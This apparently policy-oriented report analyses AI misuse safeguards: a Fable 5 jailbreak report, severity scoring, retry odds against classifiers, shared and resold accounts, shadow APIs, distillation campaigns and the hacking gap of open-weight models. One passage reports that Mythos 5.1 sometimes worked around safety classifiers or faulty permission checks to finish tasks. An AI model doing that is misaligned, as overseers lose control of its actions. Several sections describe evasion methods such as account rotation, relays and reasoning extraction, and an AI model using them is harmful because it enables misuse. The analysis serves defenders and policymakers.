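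The comparison is good evidence that the particular answers in the report weren't dangerous, but weaker evidence that the technique isn't. Anthropic tested whether other models could match what Amazon had obtained, but an attacker would use the same technique to look for flaws that other models couldn't find. Anthropic responds that the classifiers guard the most dangerous abilities more closely than the borderline ones, so getting past the safeguards on borderline abilities doesn't give access to the rest. Its account of the report doesn't describe any test of the technique on harder targets, which would have shown whether this is true.

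The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the incident. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agree that both versions are extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with an emergency order, unless officials issued it because a jailbreak existed, before anyone had judged how serious it was.

#### The new classifier

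Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in the report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and Anthropic says the answers it misses may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The company made the change even though it considered the original bypass minor.

The new classifier also raised more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how many more. Programmers lost some access to Fable so that Anthropic could block a way to get answers that Haiku would have given them anyway. The change makes sense as a way to restore the government's confidence, and perhaps as a precaution against more effective uses of the technique, but it did little to reduce the harm from the answers Amazon had reported.

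### Judging how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by how much they unblock. A minor jailbreak unblocks requests inside the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones just beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour, such as writing an exploit for one type of flaw. A universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of dangerous behaviours. Only a universal jailbreak would come close to making Fable equivalent to Mythos, and Anthropic knew of none when it redeployed Fable.

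With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing members, Anthropic also began drafting a common scale of severity. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- capability gain, or how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- breadth, or how many different targets and kinds of attack it works on
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into an attack
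- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

The four scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors can't lower the level, but they can raise it if the formula understates the danger, for instance when a narrow technique exposes a severe flaw in widely used software.

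A jailbreak that provides no capability gain stays at CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would probably score zero for capability gain, because weaker models could do the same things.

Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 that affected widely used software. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find the flaw that month, so a jailbreak that made a model find it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

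This is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, but it measures only how much one model adds to the existing danger. If three companies release equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, each can give its own jailbreaks a low score because the other two models are available. Every further careless release would lower the scores, although the attacks would be just as harmful. A government deciding whether to intervene would also want to know the total danger.

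The scores also depend on who applies the scale. Anthropic has an interest in low scores for its own models, and the rule against lowering a result doesn't help if the original scores are too low. CAISI could assess serious cases independently, as it did with the safeguards in June.

Anthropic opened a programme for researchers to report suspected jailbreaks of Fable. It also promised to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock and act immediately on the most severe cases.

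### Changes since July

#### Fewer false alarms in biology

Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, including many from people trying to understand a blood test. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

The company announced a replacement on 7 August. It had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate permitted subjects from restricted ones, to describe harmless uses in more detail. After consulting experts inside and outside the company, it produced new training examples from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this cut biology-related hand-overs by about 85 per cent.

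Patients, students and doctors gained the most. Fable still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, so professional biologists need vetted access. This is hard to avoid because a drug company and someone who wants to hurt people might ask the same question. Researchers developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen.

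Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research. It didn't report how many the classifier missed, so readers can't tell from the 85 per cent figure whether the improvement reduced security.

#### Fable 5.1

Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, looks for flaws in source code for any user. With that release, Anthropic stopped trying to restrict this ability, one of those in the Amazon report, but it continued to block exploit development.

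Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the new model because the model was better at hacking, yet reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. Both are possible if the classifier has become better at telling harmless requests from risky ones. Similarly, better evidence of age can reduce both the number of adults mistaken for minors and the number of minors mistaken for adults.

Anthropic had found no evidence of a jailbreak of Fable 5.1 rated critical, the top level of its scale, but that does not show how many less serious ones it knew about. Its internal monitoring also found cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task. Together with a few related cases, these made up less than 0.01 per cent of the answers it monitored. Such workarounds suggest that a provider may eventually have to defend its classifiers against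 the model as well as the user.

#### Traffic that the classifiers missed

A classifier can block only the conversations it runs on. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on traffic from Anthropic's contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew this from a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. The 133 million chats are not evidence that anyone misused the gap. But the Discord group had reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's system, and the same kind of system lacked this second safeguard for eleven months.

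#### The pause in general release

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Johnson reported that Anthropic was delaying its latest frontier model by six weeks, and that Amodei might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January. Anthropic had also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring and controls.

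The pause means that Anthropic's safeguards, as well as the model, now determine when it can release something to the public. An error rate that is tolerable when a jailbreak yields a modest advantage may be unacceptable when it yields a new kind of weapon. The standard for safeguards therefore has to rise with each model, so the pause doesn't imply that Fable's classifiers had become worse.

Amodei's statement refers only to general release. Anthropic could still give a new model to vetted customers first, as it did with Mythos Preview. If classifiers keep falling behind, the gap between what vetted customers can use and what everyone else can use will grow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that whether someone can misuse a model in a cyberattack depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. Holding back a release is consistent with that view, but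 the public has to rely on Anthropic's account of what the standard is and how far the classifiers fall short of it.

### Repeated attempts and new accounts

A user who keeps trying can get past even a very good classifier. Suppose that it blocks 99 per cent of attempts at a dangerous request, and that each attempt has the same 1 per cent chance of success regardless of earlier attempts. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 63 per cent for 100 attempts, but only 5 per cent if the provider closes the account after five.

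| Share of attempts blocked | 5 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 0.5% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.05% | 1% | 10% |

If the classifier lets through a tenth as many attacks, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. That is a real obstacle for someone typing by hand, but a small one for someone using a program to send requests.

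Closing the account is much more effective, but only if the attacker can't open another. With 20 accounts and five attempts on each, he can again make 100 attempts, and his chance of success returns to 63 per cent. Classifiers therefore depend on controls that stop banned users from opening new accounts.

The 99 per cent rate that Anthropic published for its new classifier can't be used in this calculation because it applies to one technique, which Anthropic had trained the classifier to recognise. An attacker would presumably try a different one. Some of the answers that get through may also be too vague to count as successes.

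Real attempts are not independent either. If a classifier always blocks 99 out of 100 techniques and always misses the other, repeating one technique chosen at random 100 times has only a 1 per cent chance of success, while trying each technique once is certain to succeed. Whoever finds the technique that works can then reuse it until Anthropic notices. Anthropic therefore aims to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale. It stores Fable conversations for 30 days, as it does Mythos conversations, partly to help it find attacks spread over many requests.

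The safety margin makes it harder to decide which accounts to close. If 4 per cent of an innocent programmer's sessions trigger a classifier, she will have about five blocked sessions after 125, and a rule that closed accounts after five blocks would soon close hers. Security students would lose their accounts even sooner. A provider can avoid this by counting only requests in the prohibited category, such as those for ransomware, or by having a person review the account first, but both give a careful attacker more attempts.

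Identity checks could connect a new account to one that Anthropic has closed, but the company asks only some users to complete them. The checks also don't identify the customers who use a model through a business's account. If a coding app sends requests from 10,000 customers to Fable and one of them is looking for a jailbreak, closing the app's account would also cut off the other 9,999, and the person responsible could move to another app.

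## Resold, shared and copied access

A provider can check the person who opens an account, but anyone with the password or API key can then use it. Suppose a user passes an identity check and shares her account with nine friends. The provider then has one verified name and one payment card for ten people's conversations. She could also connect the account to a relay, a program that passes paying strangers' requests to the model. Every request would then arrive with her credentials and from the relay's network address, wherever the strangers were.

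Sharing an account this way gets past several controls at once. The computer is in a supported country, so it passes the location check, and the translator has already passed the identity check. An age prediction system has to estimate one user's age from a mixture of algebra homework, tax questions and love letters. The pattern of use may be the provider's best clue that the account is shared, because few people write in eight languages or work 24 hours a day.

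Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a resold account through which more than a dozen unrelated customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft, in about an hour, a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Anthropic's classifiers allowed it because the research aimed to weaken a virus. The same knowledge could help someone strengthen one, so it mattered who was asking, but the account's registration details belonged to the reseller.

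### Stolen credentials

An API key is a secret string of characters that a program sends with each request. A thief who copies one can use the owner's account until someone cancels the key, and the thief looks like an established customer to the provider.

Anthropic investigated criminals it suspects of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing companies' data and demanding money not to publish it. They stole AI keys during several break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Resellers also use stolen keys, so a customer's discounted access may be billed to another company.

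### Shadow APIs

A shadow API sells programmers access to a provider's model through an undisclosed route. Much of the demand comes from places where the official API is unavailable or expensive, and some customers are scientists.

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched for these services in the published code of AI research papers. They started with 2,113 papers from two major 2024 conferences and found 92 projects that used language model APIs, 21 of them through a shadow API. They then searched the code-hosting site GitHub for other projects using the same services. By December 2025 they had found 17 services in 187 papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Individuals who disclosed no clear identity ran 15 of the services. Four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

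The researchers closely audited three popular services. Each offered the same eight models, which gave 24 endpoints, one for each model on each service. The researchers sent the same questions to these endpoints and to the official APIs.

#### What a fingerprint test shows

The researchers used a fingerprinting program called LLMmap to identify the model behind each endpoint. It sends prompts that different models tend to answer differently, then finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed because the closest match was not the advertised model. Another three matched the advertised model, but less closely than usual.

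The test's own errors can't explain this result. On endpoints the researchers set up themselves, it wrongly failed honest ones 3 per cent of the time and missed 5 per cent of substitutions. At a 3 per cent false failure rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one failure on average.

But a failure doesn't prove which model the service actually used. At two of the services, the model sold as "GPT-5" most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, but scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on competition mathematics. A model that small should have done much worse. LLMmap may have returned the nearest of its reference models when none was very close, or the services may have used different models for different requests.

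In four of the eleven cases, the closest match was a newer or larger model than the advertised one, so a failure doesn't always mean that the buyer got something worse. One service, for instance, charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash and apparently supplied the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee quality either. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed at all three services, but through them it answered only about 37 per cent of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84 per cent through Google's own API. The researchers suspect that the services saved money by reducing or switching off the model's reasoning, though they couldn't confirm it. A service could also change models after passing the test.

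#### Why buyers may not get what they paid for

The buyer sees only a model's name, a price and the answer, so a seller can charge for GPT-5, run a cheaper model and keep the difference. Easy questions may not expose the swap. One service's "GPT-4o-mini" matched Qwen2.5-7B, another small open-weight model. Qwen2.5-7B scored within two percentage points of the real GPT-4o-mini on a test of graduate-level science but 11 points lower on competition mathematics.

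Zhang and colleagues found no clear relationship between an endpoint's price and how much accuracy it lost, but 24 endpoints from three services are too few to rule one out.

Some resellers substitute a different model for the restricted one they advertise, so the number of customers overstates how many people get around the restriction. Substitution also damages research, because a scientist who tests GPT-5's safety through a shadow API may publish results about another company's model.

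### Free access turned into an API

ChatGPT, Gemini and many other chatbots offer some free use through a website or app. Outside programmers have written software that turns this free use into an API that can power a coding tool or a service with its own customers. One project turned the customer-support chatbot of Chipotle, an American restaurant chain, into a free model for programming.

*Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), published in November, was the first large study of this practice. The researchers, at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan, searched GitHub and used an AI coding agent to help examine 5,181 code repositories. They checked every project the agent selected and a sample of those it rejected, and found 513 projects that repackaged free access to 64 services.

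The researchers traced 1,588 paths through the code, each leading from an incoming request to a model and back. On 83 per cent of the paths, the software imitated the requests a provider's own website or app sends. Some projects used ChatGPT's anonymous access, so the provider had no account to close.

On 19.1 per cent of the paths, the software could choose or rotate between accounts. If each free account allowed 20 messages a day, for example, an operator with 50 accounts could send 1,000. The study didn't measure how many operators had several accounts, but Hou and colleagues cite an analysis in which the payments company Stripe suspected that 7.4 per cent of customer sign-ups at AI companies involved people abusing multiple accounts.

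The programmers created 93 per cent of the repositories in 2026, which suggests rapid growth, although some older ones may have disappeared before the search. Most probably have few users. The median project had one star, GitHub's equivalent of a like, and ten projects had 89 per cent of all the stars. Of 199 projects that the researchers could follow for three full months after the month of their creation, 110 had no further changes to their code. The study didn't measure how many requests passed through any of the projects.

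Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could obtain, 58 explicitly prohibited at least one relevant practice, such as automated access, account sharing or passing the service on to others. These terms allow a provider to close an account, but it still has to work out which of its seemingly human website visitors are programs.

### Distillation through false accounts

AI companies routinely distil their own models, training smaller, cheaper versions on the larger models' answers. Anthropic objects to other companies distilling Claude secretly and on an industrial scale.

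A company that wants to copy Claude by collecting its answers needs many accounts, because one account sending millions of questions would stand out. A Chinese company also has to get round Anthropic's rules on location and ownership. Closing the accounts doesn't undo the copying, since the company keeps the answers it has collected. Anthropic says Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the copy.

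#### The accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, of conducting 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare. By September Anthropic had attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot. It also attributed 12.1 million over two weeks in July to DeepSeek. In all, it accused seven Chinese companies, including Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime.

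Some of this traffic came from people who did not know they were using Claude. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, presented its answers as their own models' work and saved exchanges for training. One Moonshot customer who was given access to Claude in this way uploaded surveillance data about one person's movements. Anthropic thinks this customer was probably affiliated with the Chinese military.

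OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in a memo to a committee of the House of Representatives in February. In a passage quoted by The News, OpenAI wrote that users of accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways round its access restrictions, including "obfuscated third-party routers" that hid where requests came from. In written testimony to the same committee, Mahmood said that Google and xAI had also accused Chinese companies of distillation.

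A joint advisory from three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), supported the accusations in September. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad). The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and think the Chinese government probably knows about it.

#### The replies

DeepSeek and its parent company didn't immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo, according to The News. TechInformed reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not publicly answered Anthropic's February accusations at publication.

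Responding to American claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, China's Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that distillation was common in both countries. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the response as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. In September the ministry called the agencies' allegations unfounded and threatened to retaliate if the United States used them to suppress Chinese companies, according to MLex's *China rebuffs US AI-distillation allegations, vows countermeasures* (2026).

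#### How strong the evidence is

Anthropic has detailed evidence. It matched network addresses and other information attached to requests, compared some of this information with the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and checked the timing of MiniMax's campaign against that company's product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same behaviour on their own systems. But outsiders can't examine the records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports American export controls on them.

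Some claims in the agencies' advisory call for some caution. It dates DeepSeek's distillation for R1 and V3 to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models DeepSeek supposedly used include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. It also states that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Fable had been available for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. That may have been long enough, but Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving Fable, an attempt by Zhipu.

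Even accurate counts of exchanges would not show how much the models trained on them improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) pointed out that the published figures don't measure distillation's role in China's AI industry as a whole.

#### A gap in the law

Osmonbekov (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that American export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation in June. Some of the companies in the dispute can buy American AI services legally. OpenAI and Google supply the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to a Financial Times report cited by the Taiwanese outlet 台灣產經新聞網 in *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026) ("Tens of thousands of fake accounts launch 'distillation attacks'! OpenAI and Anthropic guard against copying by Chinese firms").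 OpenAI replied that it bans direct access from China but lets some companies with Chinese ties use its services from permitted places.

Alibaba can therefore legally use some of OpenAI's models but none of Anthropic's. This access doesn't entitle it to train on the models' answers, so a provider looking for distillation has to watch genuine accounts as well as false ones.

### Defences and their effects

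#### Linking related accounts

Anthropic looks for accounts that behave as a group. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Such signs can mislead, since 500 students on one university network may all ask about the same coursework in the same week. Linking accounts is still more useful than judging each one alone, because resellers expect to lose accounts and keep replacements ready. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of other customers.

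Shutting down a whole group of accounts or relays has not always worked for long. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. In May 2026 Anthropic and its partners took down relays serving life scientists, many of them virologists, in unsupported regions. The operator was back within days. Some of its customers kept using Claude through services with zero data retention, which left Anthropic with less data to investigate.

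Anthropic caught MiniMax's earlier campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. But by September, Anthropic was accusing MiniMax of running a relay service through a shell company to collect other people's conversations with American models.

#### Limits on use

Per-account limits work best against heavy users. The table shows the traffic Anthropic reported divided by the number of accounts, assuming all the accounts were equally active.

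| Company accused | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its daily peak | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 850 |
| Zhipu, over ten days | 770,609 | 273 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, over ten days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 6 |

A cap of 100 exchanges a day would have severely restricted the accounts in the first two rows and some honest programmers. It would not have affected an account that sent six a day, and Moonshot's accounts stood out only as a group.

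The American agencies say Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, which is cheaper than paying for each request. They recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use.

#### Identity checks

Anthropic closes the accounts of suspected resellers who fail its identity check, which should make large networks more expensive to run. Someone who wants 5,000 accounts would need 5,000 people willing to show their documents, or forgeries good enough to pass. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how many false accounts the checks have stopped.

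Anthropic has also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which it says people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. None of these measures stops a real person from passing the check and then renting out the account.

#### Action against resellers

台灣產經新聞網 reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. This helps because a reseller blocked by one company may use the same network to reach another's models. OpenAI's screening of intermediaries, which began in November, is too recent to judge.

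Removing the software is difficult because programmers copy it freely. Hou and colleagues found that 90 of the 513 projects they studied shared parts of their development history with at least one other. They reported all 513 to GitHub and notified the 64 services, but mention seeing GitHub's malicious-content warning on only two project pages. Four shadow APIs closed around the time of the earlier audit, but the auditors hadn't contacted them and don't claim credit.

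#### Making the answers less useful

Providers can also make answers harder to learn from. Distillers especially want a model's reasoning, the steps it works through before answering, so Claude now shows only a summary of it. One company sent over 12,000 test requests, each using a different method to extract the full reasoning. Most failed, but the company then used the methods that worked in a larger campaign.

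The American agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This could spoil a copied model without alerting its makers. But like the hidden limit that Anthropic abandoned in Fable, it would also give some honest customers worse answers without telling them why.

The clearest evidence that a defence worked concerns Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities but gave up after finding that the safeguards were spoiling its results. Its employees switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those had weaker safeguards, so Zhipu could still collect training data on hacking.

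Safeguards can also limit the damage after an access control fails. A researcher in an unsupported region got past Anthropic's location checks and spent several weeks using Claude to plan experiments on dangerous bird flu viruses. The classifiers on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher had to use Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mainly clerical help with analysing data and designing studies.

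## Open-weight models and other ways to the same capability

The bird flu researcher could keep using Claude only by switching to its weaker models. Someone Anthropic refuses altogether can try a competitor or download an open-weight model. A restriction therefore achieves little if an equally capable substitute is available. Anthropic made this point about the reported Fable 5 bypass, since weaker models could reproduce its results.

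### Why nobody can withdraw a published model

A developer that regrets publishing a model can delete the file from its website, but not from the computers of people who have downloaded it. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that publishing a highly capable model poses a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

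Publishing a model's weights also removes the safeguards that run on the provider's computers, such as classifiers and account bans. A downloaded copy is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but that training is stored in the weights, which the user can change. Toh and Jain cite an older study in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. They argue that safety tests on the original model therefore reveal little about altered versions.

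Sometimes an open-weight model has few safeguards to remove. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the open-weight model, from Zhipu (Z.ai), refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit.

Developers of open-weight models can still take precautions before publishing the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Zhipu first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that Moonshot says it reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing it. That should be harder to reverse than training a model to refuse, because the user would have to restore the ability rather than just remove the refusals.

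### The gap in general ability

Researchers usually measure the gap as the number of months between today's open-weight model and an earlier hosted model that performed about as well.

The newest estimate, from 3 December 2026, is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which used an index that puts old and new models on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days between the first time a publicly available proprietary model scored as high and the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

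Measuring the gap on the day an open-weight model is released makes open-weight models look closer to hosted ones than they usually are. Epoch AI instead calculated the gap for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found that open-weight models were an average of four months behind. This average counts an open-weight model as having caught up unless the hosted model was better by a statistically significant margin. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score higher, the average rose to six months.

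Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open models trail the best closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla favours open models, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's. The American government's testers at CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

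Public benchmarks probably understate the gap between open and closed models. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open-weight models may tune them more aggressively to public tests. Leading companies also keep some of their best models unreleased, so comparisons of released models miss part of their lead.

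### The gap in hacking

AISI measured hacking separately in July. It gave models 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, and let them attack simulated company networks called cyber ranges. GLM-5.2 did as well on the short tasks as hosted models released four months earlier, and as well on the ranges as one released nearly seven months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI considers the ranges weaker evidence because it used only a few of them. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

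In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was still well behind the best American models in cyber capabilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 exploit-building tasks, it never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the best models did so in about 20.

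Its successor is much stronger. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compared the two models on three new ranges. On one of them, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*), but ten attempts are too few to show which is better. Kimi refused none of the tasks, although Moonshot had tried to limit its ability to write exploits.

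Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. A week earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run with their cybersecurity safeguards switched off, so the best hosted models were still ahead. None of these results shows that a model could break into a well-defended company, since the ranges have no human defenders.

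Epoch AI also has a cybersecurity index, on which GLM-5.3 scored 160 in October, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the gap at six to seven months but warned that some scores came from only a few tests.

The table compares the gaps in general ability and hacking. The last hacking figure is the time between the release of Mythos 5 and the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

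| Open-weight model | Gap in general ability | Gap in hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months (CAISI) | 4 months (CAISI); 4 to 7 months (AISI) |
| Best available | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter rule, January to May (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months, October (Mantell and Stewart) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 2 months (Raschka) | About 5 months (AISI) |

These results don't show that open-weight models are consistently further behind in hacking than in general ability. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, and Epoch AI's two figures are nearly equal under the stricter rule for general ability.

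The gap also depends on the kind of hacking. In Zhipu's own tests, GLM-5.3 reproduced 84.5 per cent of the known flaws in CyberGym, about the same as Anthropic reported for Mythos 5. But on ExploitBench, which requires a model to turn flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored below Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the finding doesn't show that GLM-5.2 is more capable in biology.

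### How much time a restriction buys

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as its predecessor, attackers had to wait about seven months for a downloadable model of that standard.

Some attackers may have had a shorter wait, because GPT-5.5 also came out in April and AISI ranked its improvement in hacking alongside that of Mythos Preview. Anyone who got past GPT-5.5's safeguards would have had a strong substitute within weeks. The restriction on Mythos 5 delayed attackers by only about five months, since Anthropic released that model in June.

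Cost offers little further protection. Few people own a computer that can run a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, but others can rent one, and AISI put the cost of each successful attack at about $42.

Open-weight models take time to match each new restricted model. According to Martin, AISI cited a forecast by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that open-weight models will probably match today's best hosted models in 2027.

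#### What defenders did with the time

Some defenders in Project Glasswing and elsewhere made good use of the delay. After gaining access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. It had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months combined.

But a repair can also show attackers where the flaw was, and they can exploit it on computers where the repair hasn't been installed. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox repairs. By the autumn an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could do something similar. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described a controlled test in which it attacked six versions of Firefox using repairs that hadn't yet reached users, at a cost of about $1,000 per exploit.

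Defenders therefore need to install repairs quickly as well as find flaws quickly. If a company repairs its software in a day but takes a month to deliver the update, attackers have that month to study the repair. Hospitals and factories often take even longer to install an update, because they have to test it before putting it on machines they can't easily switch off.

In October companies disclosed so many critical flaws that some people called the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) cited a report that emergency response teams were under strain, and took this as a sign that the system was working. The disclosures show that defenders were finding flaws, but the strain suggests that seven months hadn't been enough to deal with them all.

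### Where excluded minors go

A minor looking for a substitute usually doesn't need one of the most capable models. A 15-year-old who loses his Claude account can use ChatGPT for Teens, borrow his mother's account or join a companion app that asks only for a date of birth. He could also run an open-weight model at home, where no provider would be looking for signs of his age. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year. Chatting with an invented character probably takes much less ability than frontier models have. Getting around the restriction may take him some effort, but he doesn't have to wait for open-weight models to improve.

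The evidence on what minors do is indirect. Character.AI's chief executive said that the company's earlier restrictions had driven away much of its under-18 audience. Some of those teenagers may have stopped using companion chatbots and others may have switched to a competitor. Research on other kinds of site is no clearer. Lueks and colleagues reported that visits to pornographic sites in Britain fell after age checks became compulsory, but traffic figures include adults and can't show whether a missing visitor gave up or went elsewhere.

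Pornographic sites are also an imperfect comparison, because one video site can easily replace another, whereas a teenager may be attached to a particular AI character after months of conversation. If he loses access, that attachment might make him give up or try harder to get it back.

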